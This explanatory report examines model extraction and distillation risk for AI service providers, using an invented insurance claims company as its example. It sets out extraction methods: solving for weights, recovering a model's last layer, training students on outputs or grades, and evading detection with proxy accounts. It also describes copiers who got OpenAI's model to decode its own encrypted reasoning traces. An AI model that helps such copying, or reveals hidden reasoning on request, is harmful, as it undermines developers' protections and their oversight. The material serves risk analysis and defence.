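# Model extraction and distillation risk for AI service providers

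## What does an AI service provider depend on, and what can be copied?

Many companies that sell AI products rent the underlying model from a developer such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. They send it their customers' text and build a product around its answers. In this report, the company that rents the model is the AI service provider, or provider, the company that trained it is the model developer, and the organisation that buys the product is the customer. The provider is exposed because outsiders can copy both the model it rents, sometimes through the provider's own product, and what it has added.

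The example from here on is an invented company called the claims reader, which works for an insurer. When a policyholder reports a burst pipe or a dented car, the insurer passes the file to the claims reader, whose software pulls out the facts, sorts the claim by type and urgency, and drafts a summary for a human adjuster. The company leases a frontier model, one of the most capable models on sale, to draft the summaries. It combines that model with its own written instructions, a small classifier that does the sorting, and a store of past claims.

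### The parts of the service

A model consists of its weights, the very large set of numbers that training has adjusted. Anyone who has the weights file can run the model on suitable hardware without asking anyone. Some developers publish their weights, and these models are called open-weight. The developer of the claims reader's frontier model keeps its weights private.

The claims reader reaches that model through an API, an interface that lets one program send a request to another and get an answer. The claims reader sends the text of the claim and gets back the summary, but it never receives the model's weights.

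Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a narrower task. The claims reader fine-tuned a small open-weight model on several thousand claims that experienced adjusters had already sorted. This produced a new file of weights that, unlike the original, belongs to the claims reader.

A system prompt is a set of instructions that the provider's software places in front of every request. The claims reader's prompt covers which facts matter in a water-damage claim, what to do about missing dates, and when to hand the file to a person. It is a few pages of plain text that took months of trial and error to write.

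Retrieval data is material that the software looks up and attaches to a request, so that the model can use it without having trained on it. Here, it is the store of past claims. When a new claim for a burst pipe arrives, the software fetches a few similar claims that the insurer has settled.

The last term is the reasoning trace, the intermediate text a model produces while working towards an answer. Many US developers hide the trace because it is good material for training another model, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. For its recent models, Anthropic omits the trace from responses by default and provides a summary on request.

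From the outside, all this looks like a single product. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) similarly lists the "ingredients" of a meeting summariser, as on a food label. It notes that people outside a vendor often cannot tell whether its "model" is one trained network or an assembly of several parts.

### Who holds what along the chain

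The developer is first in the chain and holds the weights. It sells access directly and usually through cloud platforms as well. Anthropic, for example, lists its own platform, Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry as channels for Claude. Some companies are both developers and cloud providers, such as Google, which trains its own models and also sells access to a competitor's through its cloud.

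The choice of channel determines who can see the traffic. CNAS explains that when a request comes through the developer's own API, the developer sees nearly everything, including the prompt and answer, the account and its payment details, the network address, and the pattern of use over time. A request for Claude through Bedrock goes to Amazon, and Anthropic may see little or none of it. Amazon promises its customers that it does not share their inputs and outputs with model developers. That promise gives the claims reader, whose files are full of medical notes and home addresses, a reason to buy through Bedrock, but it also makes it harder for a developer to spot someone copying its model.

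A provider may also use a router, a service such as OpenRouter that passes requests to one of several models through a single interface. Routers find the cheapest adequate model for a task and switch to another when one fails. But a router can use its own credentials with the model's host, so the host sees the router and not the claims reader. It can also spread one customer's requests over several hosts, so no host sees the whole pattern. CNAS distinguishes these ordinary businesses from "transfer stations", resellers that sell access without the developer's permission, largely to users in China, where some US developers do not offer their models.

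The provider is next in the chain and holds the widest mix of assets: the system prompt, the classifier, the retrieval store, logs of requests and answers, and the API key that lets its software use the leased model. The provider also hides individual users from the developer, which sees one busy account even if the insurer has 400 adjusters. The insurer, at the end of the chain, holds its own claims files, a set of logins and the finished summaries, but no part of the model.

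### Distillation, extraction and weight theft

Public discussion tends to run these together, and the difference matters for working out who could do what to whom.

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The technique itself is legitimate. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accuses three Chinese companies of abusing it, acknowledges that developers routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. CNAS gives other examples: Black Forest Labs distilled its premium image generator into smaller open-weight models, the Allen Institute for AI used distillation in building its open model Olmo 3, and OpenAI sells tools that let business customers make custom versions of its models this way. A joint advisory from the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity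 agency CISA, quoted in Kobie's *What is AI distillation?* (2026), calls the technique "legitimate and useful" in research before condemning its use by Chinese firms. In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, distinguished distillation that makes models smaller and more efficient from the "large-scale, covert industrial" kind, as reported in Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

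Whether a given case is acceptable therefore depends on permission, not on the procedure. Unauthorised distillation is distillation that the teacher model's developer has not permitted. Anthropic calls this "illicit" distillation. CNAS prefers "adversarial", but defines it more narrowly, as copying on behalf of a foreign adversary or of companies under its jurisdiction. That definition suits a paper on national security, but it is less useful to a provider because it leaves out domestic competitors.

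Model extraction means recovering a model's behaviour or parameters by querying it. Unauthorised distillation is one form, and other forms target the parameters themselves. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) traces this research from 2016, when researchers copied simple models such as decision trees and small neural networks with a moderate number of queries, to 2024, when Carlini and colleagues recovered part of the weights of commercial language models through the interface alone. Those partial weights are far from a working copy, so training a student model on the original's answers is a more practical way to reproduce what it does.

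Weight theft means stealing the file that contains the model's weights. The thief gets an exact copy of the model and can run it at once. Stealing the file requires breaking into the developer's or a cloud platform's systems, or recruiting an insider, and developers have spent heavily on guarding against both. CNAS stresses that copying through the interface bypasses those defences, because the copier never needs the file. A thief cannot steal the frontier model's weights from the claims reader, which never had them, but could steal the weights of its classifier. Someone could also use the claims reader's account to distil the frontier model.

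### A provider that trains on its supplier's answers

To cut its API bill, the claims reader could train a small model on a year of claims it has on file, paired with the leased model's answers, until the small model can do the routine work. This is distillation, and a competitor of the developer would use the same procedure. Is the claims reader allowed to do this?

OpenAI and Anthropic both give business customers ownership of the outputs but restrict what they may train with them. Whether a customer may train a small model on those outputs depends on its contract with the developer, and mostly on what the small model does and who may have it.

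Under OpenAI's Services Agreement of May 2025, a business may not use outputs to develop models that compete with OpenAI's products and services. (OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, still refer to that agreement.) There are two exceptions. A business may build models meant mainly to categorise, classify or organise data, provided it does not distribute them or make them commercially available to third parties. It may also fine-tune OpenAI's own models through OpenAI's service. A new claims sorter that stays on the claims reader's servers seems to be allowed under the first exception, but this is arguable, because the insurer pays for a service in which the sorter runs and it is unclear whether that makes the sorter commercially available.

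Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid business users to train competing models without its approval. Its help article *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* allows, for example, tools that categorise content, extract information or summarise, but not general-purpose chatbots or models for open-ended text generation. A small model that only drafts claim summaries is probably allowed, because it is a summarisation tool even though it also generates text. But the article also requires written permission for any model training and prohibits "Using Outputs as training targets for models", which, taken literally, rules out the classifiers it allows. The more sensible reading is that Anthropic means competing models throughout, since that is the restriction in the contract. A provider whose business depends on its Anthropic account would be wise to get that reading confirmed in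 writing.

The rules on distillation depend on the teacher model. CNAS notes that some developers permit distillation of their models, and that OpenRouter has a setting, which users must switch on, that limits requests to those models.

### What the claims reader has to lose

A model asset is anything of value in an AI service that someone can copy. The claims reader's service contains the following assets, including a leased model it does not own.

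| Asset | Who holds it | Who could copy it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| The leased frontier model | The developer, and any cloud platform that hosts it | An intruder or insider at either could steal the weights. Anyone able to send enough questions, including through the claims reader's product, could train a student on the answers. |
| The fine-tuned classifier | The claims reader | An intruder or a departing employee could take the file. A user who submits many claims and records how the product sorts them could train an imitation. |
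| The system prompt | The claims reader; the model's host receives it with each request | A user might coax the model into repeating it. Staff could simply take the text. |
| The store of past claims | The claims reader, on the insurer's behalf; excerpts reach the model's host | A user could phrase questions that draw out other people's cases. An intruder could take the whole store. |
| The interaction logs | The claims reader; the model's host may keep copies for a time | An intruder or insider could take them and would have a training set ready to use. |
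| The behaviour of the service as a whole | Nobody, since it is not a file | A competitor with a trial account, or the insurer itself, could collect summaries and train a replacement. |

*A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, 2025) divides attacks on language models in much the same way, into those that copy what the model does, those that recover its training data and those that steal its prompts. The risk of training data being recovered gives the claims reader an extra reason to be careful with the classifier, which was trained on real people's claims.

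The insurer in the last row supplied the claims, receives every summary, and has adjusters who correct the bad ones. If it decides to bring the work in-house, it already has most of what it would need to train a student, without any unauthorized access. Whether it may do so depends on its contract with the claims reader and on the developer's restrictions, which can apply to the provider's users as well as the provider.

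### Why the insurer has no contract with the developer

Large organisations select, contract with, monitor and eventually leave their suppliers through a process called third-party risk management. The insurer's process will cover the claims reader, since the two have signed a contract. The model developer is a fourth party, a supplier's supplier, and the insurer has normally signed nothing with it. The claims reader opened the account, accepted the terms and pays the bill, so it is the "Customer" in the developers' terms. The insurer is only one of its "Users" in Anthropic's terms or "End Users" in OpenAI's. OpenAI's agreement also excludes any right or claim for third parties, so an insurer that loses its service because OpenAI has suspended the claims reader has no claim against OpenAI under that agreement. Sheh and Geappen describe a hospital in the same position, buying a chatbot for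 its doctors from the firm that configures it. They advise the hospital to find out at least who created the underlying model and which version it is getting, so that it can watch for announcements of problems. The insurer would have to ask the claims reader for this information.

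## How is a model copied through its interface, and how good is the copy?

Someone who can only send questions to a model can copy it either by solving for its weights or by training another model on its answers. Solving for the weights can produce an exact copy, but only of a small model or a single part of a large one. Nearly all the commercial risk comes from training on the answers, which works on models of any size, though the copy is approximate.

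### Solving for the weights of a small model

Logistic regression is one of the simplest models in business use. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant b, and converts the total s into a probability p:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, and p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A model with d inputs has d + 1 unknowns, which are its d weights and one constant. Rearranging the formula gives ln(p / (1 − p)) = s, so anyone who chooses the inputs and sees the probability gets one linear equation in the unknowns from each query. With d + 1 of these equations, they can find all the unknowns.

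Suppose the claims reader ran a tiny model of this kind. It takes the size of a claim in thousands of dollars (x₁) and the number of earlier claims by the same policyholder (x₂), and returns the probability that the file needs human review. Someone trying to copy the model submits three invented claims.

| x₁ | x₂ | Probability returned | ln(p / (1 − p)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.119 | −2.0 | b = −2 |
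| 1 | 0 | 0.269 | −1.0 | w₁ + b = −1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.378 | −0.5 | w₂ + b = −0.5 |

The constant is −2, so w₁ is 1 and w₂ is 1.5, and the copier now has the whole model. For a $2,000 claim from someone with one earlier claim, the copier can calculate without another query that s is 2 + 1.5 − 2 = 1.5 and the probability is 0.818. Any three claims are enough to recover the model, provided they do not lie on one straight line when plotted.

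Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, copied models they had trained themselves on public data. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the originals on every test input. At Google's prices of the time, a copy cost less than ten cents, regardless of how much data the owner had used to train the original.

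The method also worked on small neural networks, although their equations are not linear and the copier has to solve them by numerical fitting. Copying a network with 2,225 unknown parameters took 11,125 queries, and the copy agreed with the original on 99.96% of test cases. For decision trees, the researchers instead used the returned confidence score to identify which branch an input had reached, then varied one feature of the input at a time to find where the branches split.

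All of this uses the probabilities that the interface returns. They are more informative than labels because they show how far a case lies from the dividing line between two classes, as well as which side it is on. Tramèr and colleagues still made copies from labels alone that matched the originals on more than 99% of inputs, but for some types of model they needed up to 100 times as many queries.

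### Recovering one layer of a commercial language model

A language model has far too many weights to solve for all of them this way. But with OpenAI's permission, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the last layer of several of OpenAI's commercial models (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024).

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To choose the next token, it scores every token in its vocabulary, which for GPT-4 had about 100,000 entries. It computes these scores by multiplying a much shorter list of numbers, called the hidden state, by a large table of weights, called the last layer.

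In a toy model with a hidden state of two numbers and a vocabulary of five tokens, each list of five scores is the first hidden number times one fixed column of the table, plus the second hidden number times another. The two columns are the same for every prompt, so once a copier has two independent lists of scores, every further list is a combination of them. The copier can therefore count the independent lists to learn that the hidden state has two numbers.

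The real attack does the same on a larger scale. The collected scores form a matrix Q = W · H, where W is the last layer and H holds the hidden states. The rank of Q (its number of independent lists) cannot exceed the length of the hidden state. The researchers sent more random prompts than the hidden state has numbers, then applied singular value decomposition, which sorts the independent directions in a table by size. On Pythia-1.4B, an open-weight model whose hidden state has 2,048 numbers, the sizes dropped sharply after direction 2,047.

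The same operation yields the layer itself, but with its columns mixed together in an unknown way. Carlini and colleagues proved that no number of queries can undo the mixing in a standard language model, because models with different mixings can give identical answers.

No commercial API returned the full list of scores, but OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let users raise or lower the score of any token. The researchers used these two features to rebuild the full list a few tokens at a time. Recovering the whole layer cost $4 for a small model called ada and $12 for a larger one called babbage. For two versions of GPT-3.5, they recovered only the length of the hidden state, for $200 and $800, and estimated that recovering the whole layer would have cost about $2,000 and $8,000. OpenAI confirmed the lengths.

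The researchers notified the affected companies in December 2023. According to their blog post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Google changed its API after the usual 90 days and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. Both limited requests that combine log-probabilities with adjusted scores, which made the attack considerably more expensive but still possible. Anthropic had never let users adjust scores, so its models were not vulnerable.

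The copier gained little that a business could use. The post says the attack probably could not extend to a whole model, because it fails at the first nonlinear step in the network. API details still leak facts of this kind. *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, later work by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, shows that 20 log-probabilities from a single call are enough to tell which number format a model computes in. A rival would learn something about the developer's engineering from this, but nothing it could sell to a customer such as an insurer.

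### Training a student on the answers

Distillation has four steps: choose prompts, collect the teacher's answers, filter them, and train the student.

The prompts determine what the student learns. A copier may already have them, as the insurer has its claims files, or may have a model write them. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tried to copy ChatGPT's ability to answer factual questions. They started from ten examples and had ChatGPT write 6,000 more in the same style.

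Collecting outputs usually means sending the prompts to an API and saving the responses, but it can also be done without involving the developer. For a second, broader data set, the same researchers gathered conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online.

Filtering removes answers that would teach the student nothing or teach it errors. Gudibande's group dropped duplicates and non-English conversations, which cut one source from about 90,000 conversations to 50,000. A more refined method weights answers instead of keeping or discarding them. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) estimate at each training step how much an answer would help the student on a separate set of test problems, and give more helpful answers more weight. Weighting matters most when a developer has deliberately degraded its outputs.

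Training then adjusts the student's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the student's outputs are from the teacher's. The form of the loss depends on what the teacher's interface returns.

#### When the teacher's probabilities are available

The classic distillation loss comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015). The three worked at Google and wanted to compress large models into smaller ones that were cheaper to run, so they had full access to the large model, called the teacher.

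Hinton and his co-authors started from the idea that the probabilities a teacher model gives to wrong answers are informative. Suppose a claims classifier gives scores of 4 to "water damage", 2 to "storm damage" and 0 to "theft". The usual conversion turns these into probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. A student model trained only on the label "water damage" doesn't learn that this claim looked somewhat like a storm claim and hardly at all like a theft. To make these similarities show up more clearly in the probabilities, they divide every score by a number T, the temperature, before converting it. With T = 2, the probabilities become 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%.

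The student trains on these softened probabilities and, where someone knows the correct label, on that as well. In the notation of *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Data Augmentation on Knowledge Distillation* (2020), slightly simplified, the loss is:

L = (1 − α) · CE(student, correct label) + α · T² · KL(softened student, softened teacher)

CE, or cross-entropy, grows as the student gives the correct label a lower probability. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the mismatch between two sets of probabilities. α sets the balance between the two terms, and Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results when they put most of the emphasis on the teacher term. The factor T² compensates for softening, which reduces the teacher's influence on the student's weights by about the same factor.

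"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports tests of this method on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a small one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the small one also learned from the large one's softened probabilities, it made 74. In a further test, the researchers removed every 3 from the small network's training examples. After a correction for how rarely it predicted "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. Its only information about 3s came from the probabilities the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

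#### When only text comes back

An outsider querying a commercial language model usually sees none of this. The answer is a string of tokens, and the loss is simply the student's surprise at each one:

L = − Σ ln p(next token of the teacher's answer, given the prompt and the answer so far)

If the teacher's summary begins "Burst pipe" and the student gave those two words probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the loss so far is 0.69 + 0.22 = 0.91. Training adjusts the weights to raise both probabilities. This student gets only the tokens the teacher chose, without the probabilities for every alternative that Hinton's student received. A copier can make up for some of the missing information by collecting more answers or longer ones, such as reasoning traces.

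Some researchers have tried more elaborate methods on the same text, such as training the student to prefer the teacher's answers to its own. The gains were small, as the 2026 results below show.

#### When the teacher grades the student

The teacher can also score the student's own answers. The student generates several answers to the same prompt, and reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. For example, if four draft summaries of a claim score 9, 6, 5 and 4, the average is 6. Training then makes the first draft more likely and the last two less likely, while the second stays roughly as likely as before.

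A copier can have the teacher model grade the student model's answers. Each grade is only a few tokens long, and the student trains on its own writing instead of imitating someone else's. Hiding the teacher's reasoning trace does not prevent this kind of copying, because the teacher never has to show how it would have solved the problem.

Anthropic reported in February 2026 that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had used Claude in this way, giving it grading tasks built around a scoring guide. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes Claude grading answers for two more Chinese companies, Xiaomi and Zhipu. In one of Zhipu's campaigns, Claude graded answers from another US developer's model. Neither report measures how much the grading improved the student models.

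### What the answers cost

The three campaigns that Anthropic described in February 2026 came to about 16 million exchanges. It did not put a price on them, but a rough estimate needs only two assumptions. Suppose that the average answer had 2,000 tokens and that output cost $25 per million tokens, the list price of Claude Opus 4.5 at its launch in November 2025. Then:

16 million × 2,000 = 32 billion tokens, and 32,000 million-token units × $25 = $800,000

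The total moves in proportion to either assumption.

| Exchanges | Output tokens each | Price per million | Cost of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 2,000 | $15 | $480,000 |
| 16 million | 2,000 | $25 | $800,000 |
| 16 million | 10,000 (long reasoning) | $25 | $4,000,000 |
| 10,000 claim summaries | 500 | $25 | $125 |

Prompts cost extra. At 1,000 tokens each and $5 per million tokens, they would add $80,000 to each of the first three rows. But a copier that uses stolen cards or API keys, as some of these campaigns did, may pay much less than list price.

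These figures suggest that copying a model can be cheaper than training one, at least for a company that already has a decent model to start from. The 2024 post on *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* recalled that most people, including its authors, had thought it generally would not be. The starting model matters because the copier needs a student capable of learning from the answers, as well as the answers themselves.

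The last row of the table is the most relevant to the claims reader. A competitor could buy 10,000 summaries directly from the frontier model for about the price of a good dinner, but they would not reflect the claims reader's instructions or past claims. To get summaries that do, the competitor would have to run its claims through the claims reader's product, which would cost $10,000 at an assumed $1 per claim.

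### How good were the early copies?

In early 2023, several research groups fine-tuned small open-weight models on ChatGPT's answers and announced that the models came close to matching it. Gudibande and his co-authors tested this claim by training models with between 1.5 billion and 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. They evaluated the models in two ways.

About 70 crowd workers compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated roughly 70% of the copies' answers as equal or better. But on standard tests of knowledge and coding, the copies trained on broad data did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes did worse.

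Crowd workers who did not know the subject missed the copies' errors because the copies had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the student model did the same 13% of the time before training and 81% afterwards. The agreement between one ChatGPT answer and another was 83%.

The narrow copies went differently. On Natural Questions, a test of factual questions that people had typed into Google, Gudibande and colleagues got these scores:

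| Student | Before training | After broad ChatGPT data | After 6,000 narrow examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| 13 billion weights | 20 | 15 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31, so the larger student closed about two thirds of the gap with 6,000 targeted examples, while the much bigger broad set lowered its score. The researchers concluded that companies with a strong base model of their own had little to fear. They thought companies that had fine-tuned somebody else's model on their own data, as with the claims reader, might be more exposed.

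### What changed in 2025

That paper's title called imitation a "false promise", but for general ability that conclusion did not last. Open-weight models became much better, so students started from a higher level, and new reasoning models produced traces that showed students how to work through a problem.

DeepSeek provided the clearest demonstration in January 2025, in the paper that introduced its reasoning model R1. The company fine-tuned six smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 examples that it had produced largely with R1. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for US high-school students, R1 scored 79.8% and the distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6%. When DeepSeek instead trained the same 32-billion-weight starting model through large-scale reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, without R1's answers, it scored only 47.0%. But DeepSeek was copying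 its own model and had access to all of its reasoning traces, and an outsider would have less information.

A few weeks later, Muennighoff and colleagues published the s1 experiment, which used an outside teacher and very little data. They collected 59,000 questions, each with a reasoning trace and answer from a Google Gemini model, then kept 1,000 that were difficult, varied and well formed. Fine-tuning a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on these took 26 minutes on 16 high-end chips. The model's score on the same exam rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. Training on a random 1,000 questions raised it to only 36.7%, while training on all 59,000 raised it to 53.3%, slightly more than the chosen 1,000 did.

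The exam has only 30 problems, so the step from 50.0% to 53.3% is a single problem, and even the gap between the chosen and random sets is only four. The increase from 8 correct answers to 15 is less likely to be luck. Qwen probably already had most of the knowledge, since 1,000 examples seem too few to teach a model that much mathematics, and the traces taught it to apply that knowledge in longer reasoning. Gudibande's group had similarly described fine-tuning as a way to draw out knowledge a model already has.

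### What the newest measurements show

In 2026, Allouah and colleagues used recent commercial models as teachers. Their student was Llama-3.2-3B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop. They trained it on worked solutions from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, then tested it on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems.

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH |
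|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash solutions | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 solutions | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini solutions | 54.8% | 14.8% |

The GSM8K column shows a very large gain, but a starting score below 1% probably means that the untrained model was not answering in a usable form. Part of the gain must come from learning to write out the steps and finish with an answer. On the harder problems, worked solutions added between one and five percentage points over plain answers. A student model this small can learn the routine of school arithmetic from a frontier model, but evidently not its mathematical ability.

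The same experiments suggest that hiding the full reasoning trace protects a model only partly. The student still learned from summaries of the reasoning, though less than from full traces and generally more than from bare answers.

A copier's choice of training method seems to matter less than one might expect. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods under the same conditions. The teacher was a Llama model with 70 billion weights, the student was a Llama model with 8 billion, and each method had 1,000 queries. Average accuracy over six tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics ranged from 55.8% to 61.1%. Plain training on the teacher's text reached 61.10%, and the best of the elaborate methods reached 61.12%. The comparison gives no score for the teacher or the untrained student, so it does not show how much any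 method improved the student.

A copy can acquire a model's ability without its manner, and so can compete with the original without sounding like it. One method, Model Leeching, kept only the bare answer from each of the teacher's responses. Its student was almost as accurate as the best students, at 61.05%, but its writing was far less like the teacher's, with a similarity score of 0.07 against 0.34 for plain training. The 2023 copies showed the reverse, with the manner but not the ability.

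More queries did not reliably improve the copy. When Liu and colleagues went from 100 queries to 10,000, the student model's accuracy stayed about the same with plain training and fell with Model Leeching. The student's developer had already trained it to follow instructions, so it may have had little left to learn from general questions.

Real campaigns have collected much larger numbers of exchanges. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that, in its own research, distillation produced significant gains in coding, reasoning and software tool use with fewer exchanges than those campaigns had collected. It also found that gains could spread to subjects the exchanges hardly touched, including biology and cybersecurity. If these findings hold, general ability is easier to copy than the 2023 results suggested.

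The claim warrants caution because Anthropic is the injured party, is arguing for stronger action against copying, and published neither the number of exchanges nor the size of the gains. Still, it fits the public evidence reasonably well. The s1 experiment got a large improvement from 1,000 good examples, and DeepSeek's students came within a few points of their teacher with 800,000, a twentieth of the 16 million exchanges in the February report. Nobody has publicly measured how close a student can get to today's best commercial models across everything they do.

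### Copying one task

We can judge the risk to the claims reader without that measurement. Its competitor only needs a model that sorts and summarises insurance claims about as well as the claims reader does, not one that can also write code or prove theorems. Carlini and colleagues distinguish fidelity, where the copy matches the original on every input, from accuracy, where it performs as well on a particular kind of task. Accuracy on claims is enough for the competitor to take the claims reader's customers.

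A narrow task is easier to copy. The prompts are easy to choose because they are simply claims, the answers are short, and a small student may be enough because it doesn't need a frontier model's general knowledge. The answers also reflect the claims reader's own months of work on the system prompt, which affects which facts each summary includes and in what order. A student trained on enough summaries will learn that pattern without ever seeing the prompt.

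The copier can also measure how good the copy is if the task is narrow. General-purpose models are difficult to judge, as the crowd workers of 2023 found. To test a copied claims sorter, a competitor can hold back 1,000 claims from training and count how often the copy and the original disagree. If they agree on 960, the competitor knows that the copy matches the original about 96% of the time and can decide whether the 40 disagreements matter.

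Two things are harder to copy. The first is the store of past claims. Some of its contents appear in the summaries, but the student sees only those fragments and cannot look anything up. The second is any change the claims reader makes later. If the insurer starts covering electric-car batteries, the claims reader can rewrite its instructions and add the first settled cases to its store within days. Until the copier collects examples of such claims, the student must rely on what it knew before it was trained.

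## Who has copied models at scale, and how strong is the evidence?

Between February and September 2026, US developers and the US government accused eight Chinese companies of copying American models through their interfaces. Most of the evidence is in the accusers' own logs, and they have published little of it. There is good public evidence that large-scale copying took place, but much weaker evidence that Chinese companies owe their progress mainly to copying. None of the published cases concerns an ordinary provider such as the claims reader.

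### The accusations

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, made such an accusation as early as January 2025, Wildeford writes in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*. Detailed figures came in February 2026. That month, OpenAI told a House committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to access US models, according to Just Security. Google also reported more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its Gemini model.

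Anthropic followed on February 23 with a fuller account. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek, probably the best known of the three, produced less than 1% of the traffic by Anthropic's count. The campaigns targeted coding, reasoning and agentic ability, which is a model's ability to carry out multi-step tasks with software tools.

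In an April White House memo quoted by ASIS International, Michael Kratsios accused the copiers of "leveraging tens of thousands of proxy accounts to evade detection". *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote to US lawmakers in late June about a new campaign. In the letter, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5 to operators affiliated with Alibaba, using more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts.

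The US government made its most specific accusations on September 8, 2026, in a joint NSA, CISA and FBI advisory on industrial-scale distillation. The agencies name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, which is Zhipu's name outside China. They write that these companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

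Anthropic published its largest figures the same month. It accused seven companies and gave totals for five.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period (2026) | What the company was after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | Reasoning traces, software engineering, long agentic tasks |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | Reasoning traces |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Reasoning traces |
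| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | Reasoning traces, grading of answers, cybersecurity skills |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | New answers to its own users' conversations and coding sessions |

The totals cover periods ranging from two weeks to three months, so the totals alone are not enough to rank the companies. Moonshot averaged about 250,000 exchanges a day over the 92 days from May to July. DeepSeek's total was about half as large, but it averaged more than 860,000 exchanges a day over 14 days.

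The exchanges also served different purposes. Anthropic found that Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already taken from Claude, so its 3.4 million exchanges did not produce 3.4 million new training examples. Some of Moonshot's exchanges were live questions from its own customers that it quietly passed on to Claude.

Alibaba's 151 million exchanges overlap with the 28.8 million in the June letter, so adding the two figures would count some exchanges twice. The figures are at least consistent. Subtracting all 28.8 million leaves about 122 million for the 56 days after June 5, or 2.2 million a day, which is below the campaign's peak of nearly 3 million a day reported by Anthropic.

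Anthropic described the methods of the other two companies, SenseTime and MiniMax, but gave no totals. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Anthropic said MiniMax used a shell company to run its own resale service for Claude and OpenAI's models, apparently to collect the conversations that passed through it.

OpenAI's case, published on September 30, was far smaller. In *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, Johnson (2026) reports 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25, and 15,000 suspicious users by July 28, when OpenAI shut the operation down. The average of four prompts per user over the two days would not look suspicious on any single account.

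OpenAI encrypts its models' reasoning traces to hide them. The copiers pasted encrypted text from one conversation into another and asked the model to write it out in plain language. The model could read the text and did as they asked. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reports that nobody broke the encryption or got into a database.

The most recent evidence is a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, job advertisements, company disclosures and government documents, reported in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Reuters concluded that distilling US models has moved from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use in China. Chinese companies have built software to automate distillation and employ specialists to prepare the material for training smaller models.

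### How a developer works out who is asking

People don't open fraudulent accounts in their employer's name, so a developer that suspects copying has to work out which accounts belong together and then who is behind them.

Anthropic grouped DeepSeek's accounts by shared payment methods, identical patterns of use and coordinated timing. It then used request metadata, the technical details sent with each request, to trace the accounts to particular researchers at the company. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic relied on metadata and network infrastructure, and checked the timing against the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

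Metadata that leads to a named employee is strong evidence of who sent a request, but not of who ordered it. The switch to the new model is weak evidence by itself, because many honest heavy users also switch on release day. It adds to the case only because Anthropic already had other reasons to suspect MiniMax.

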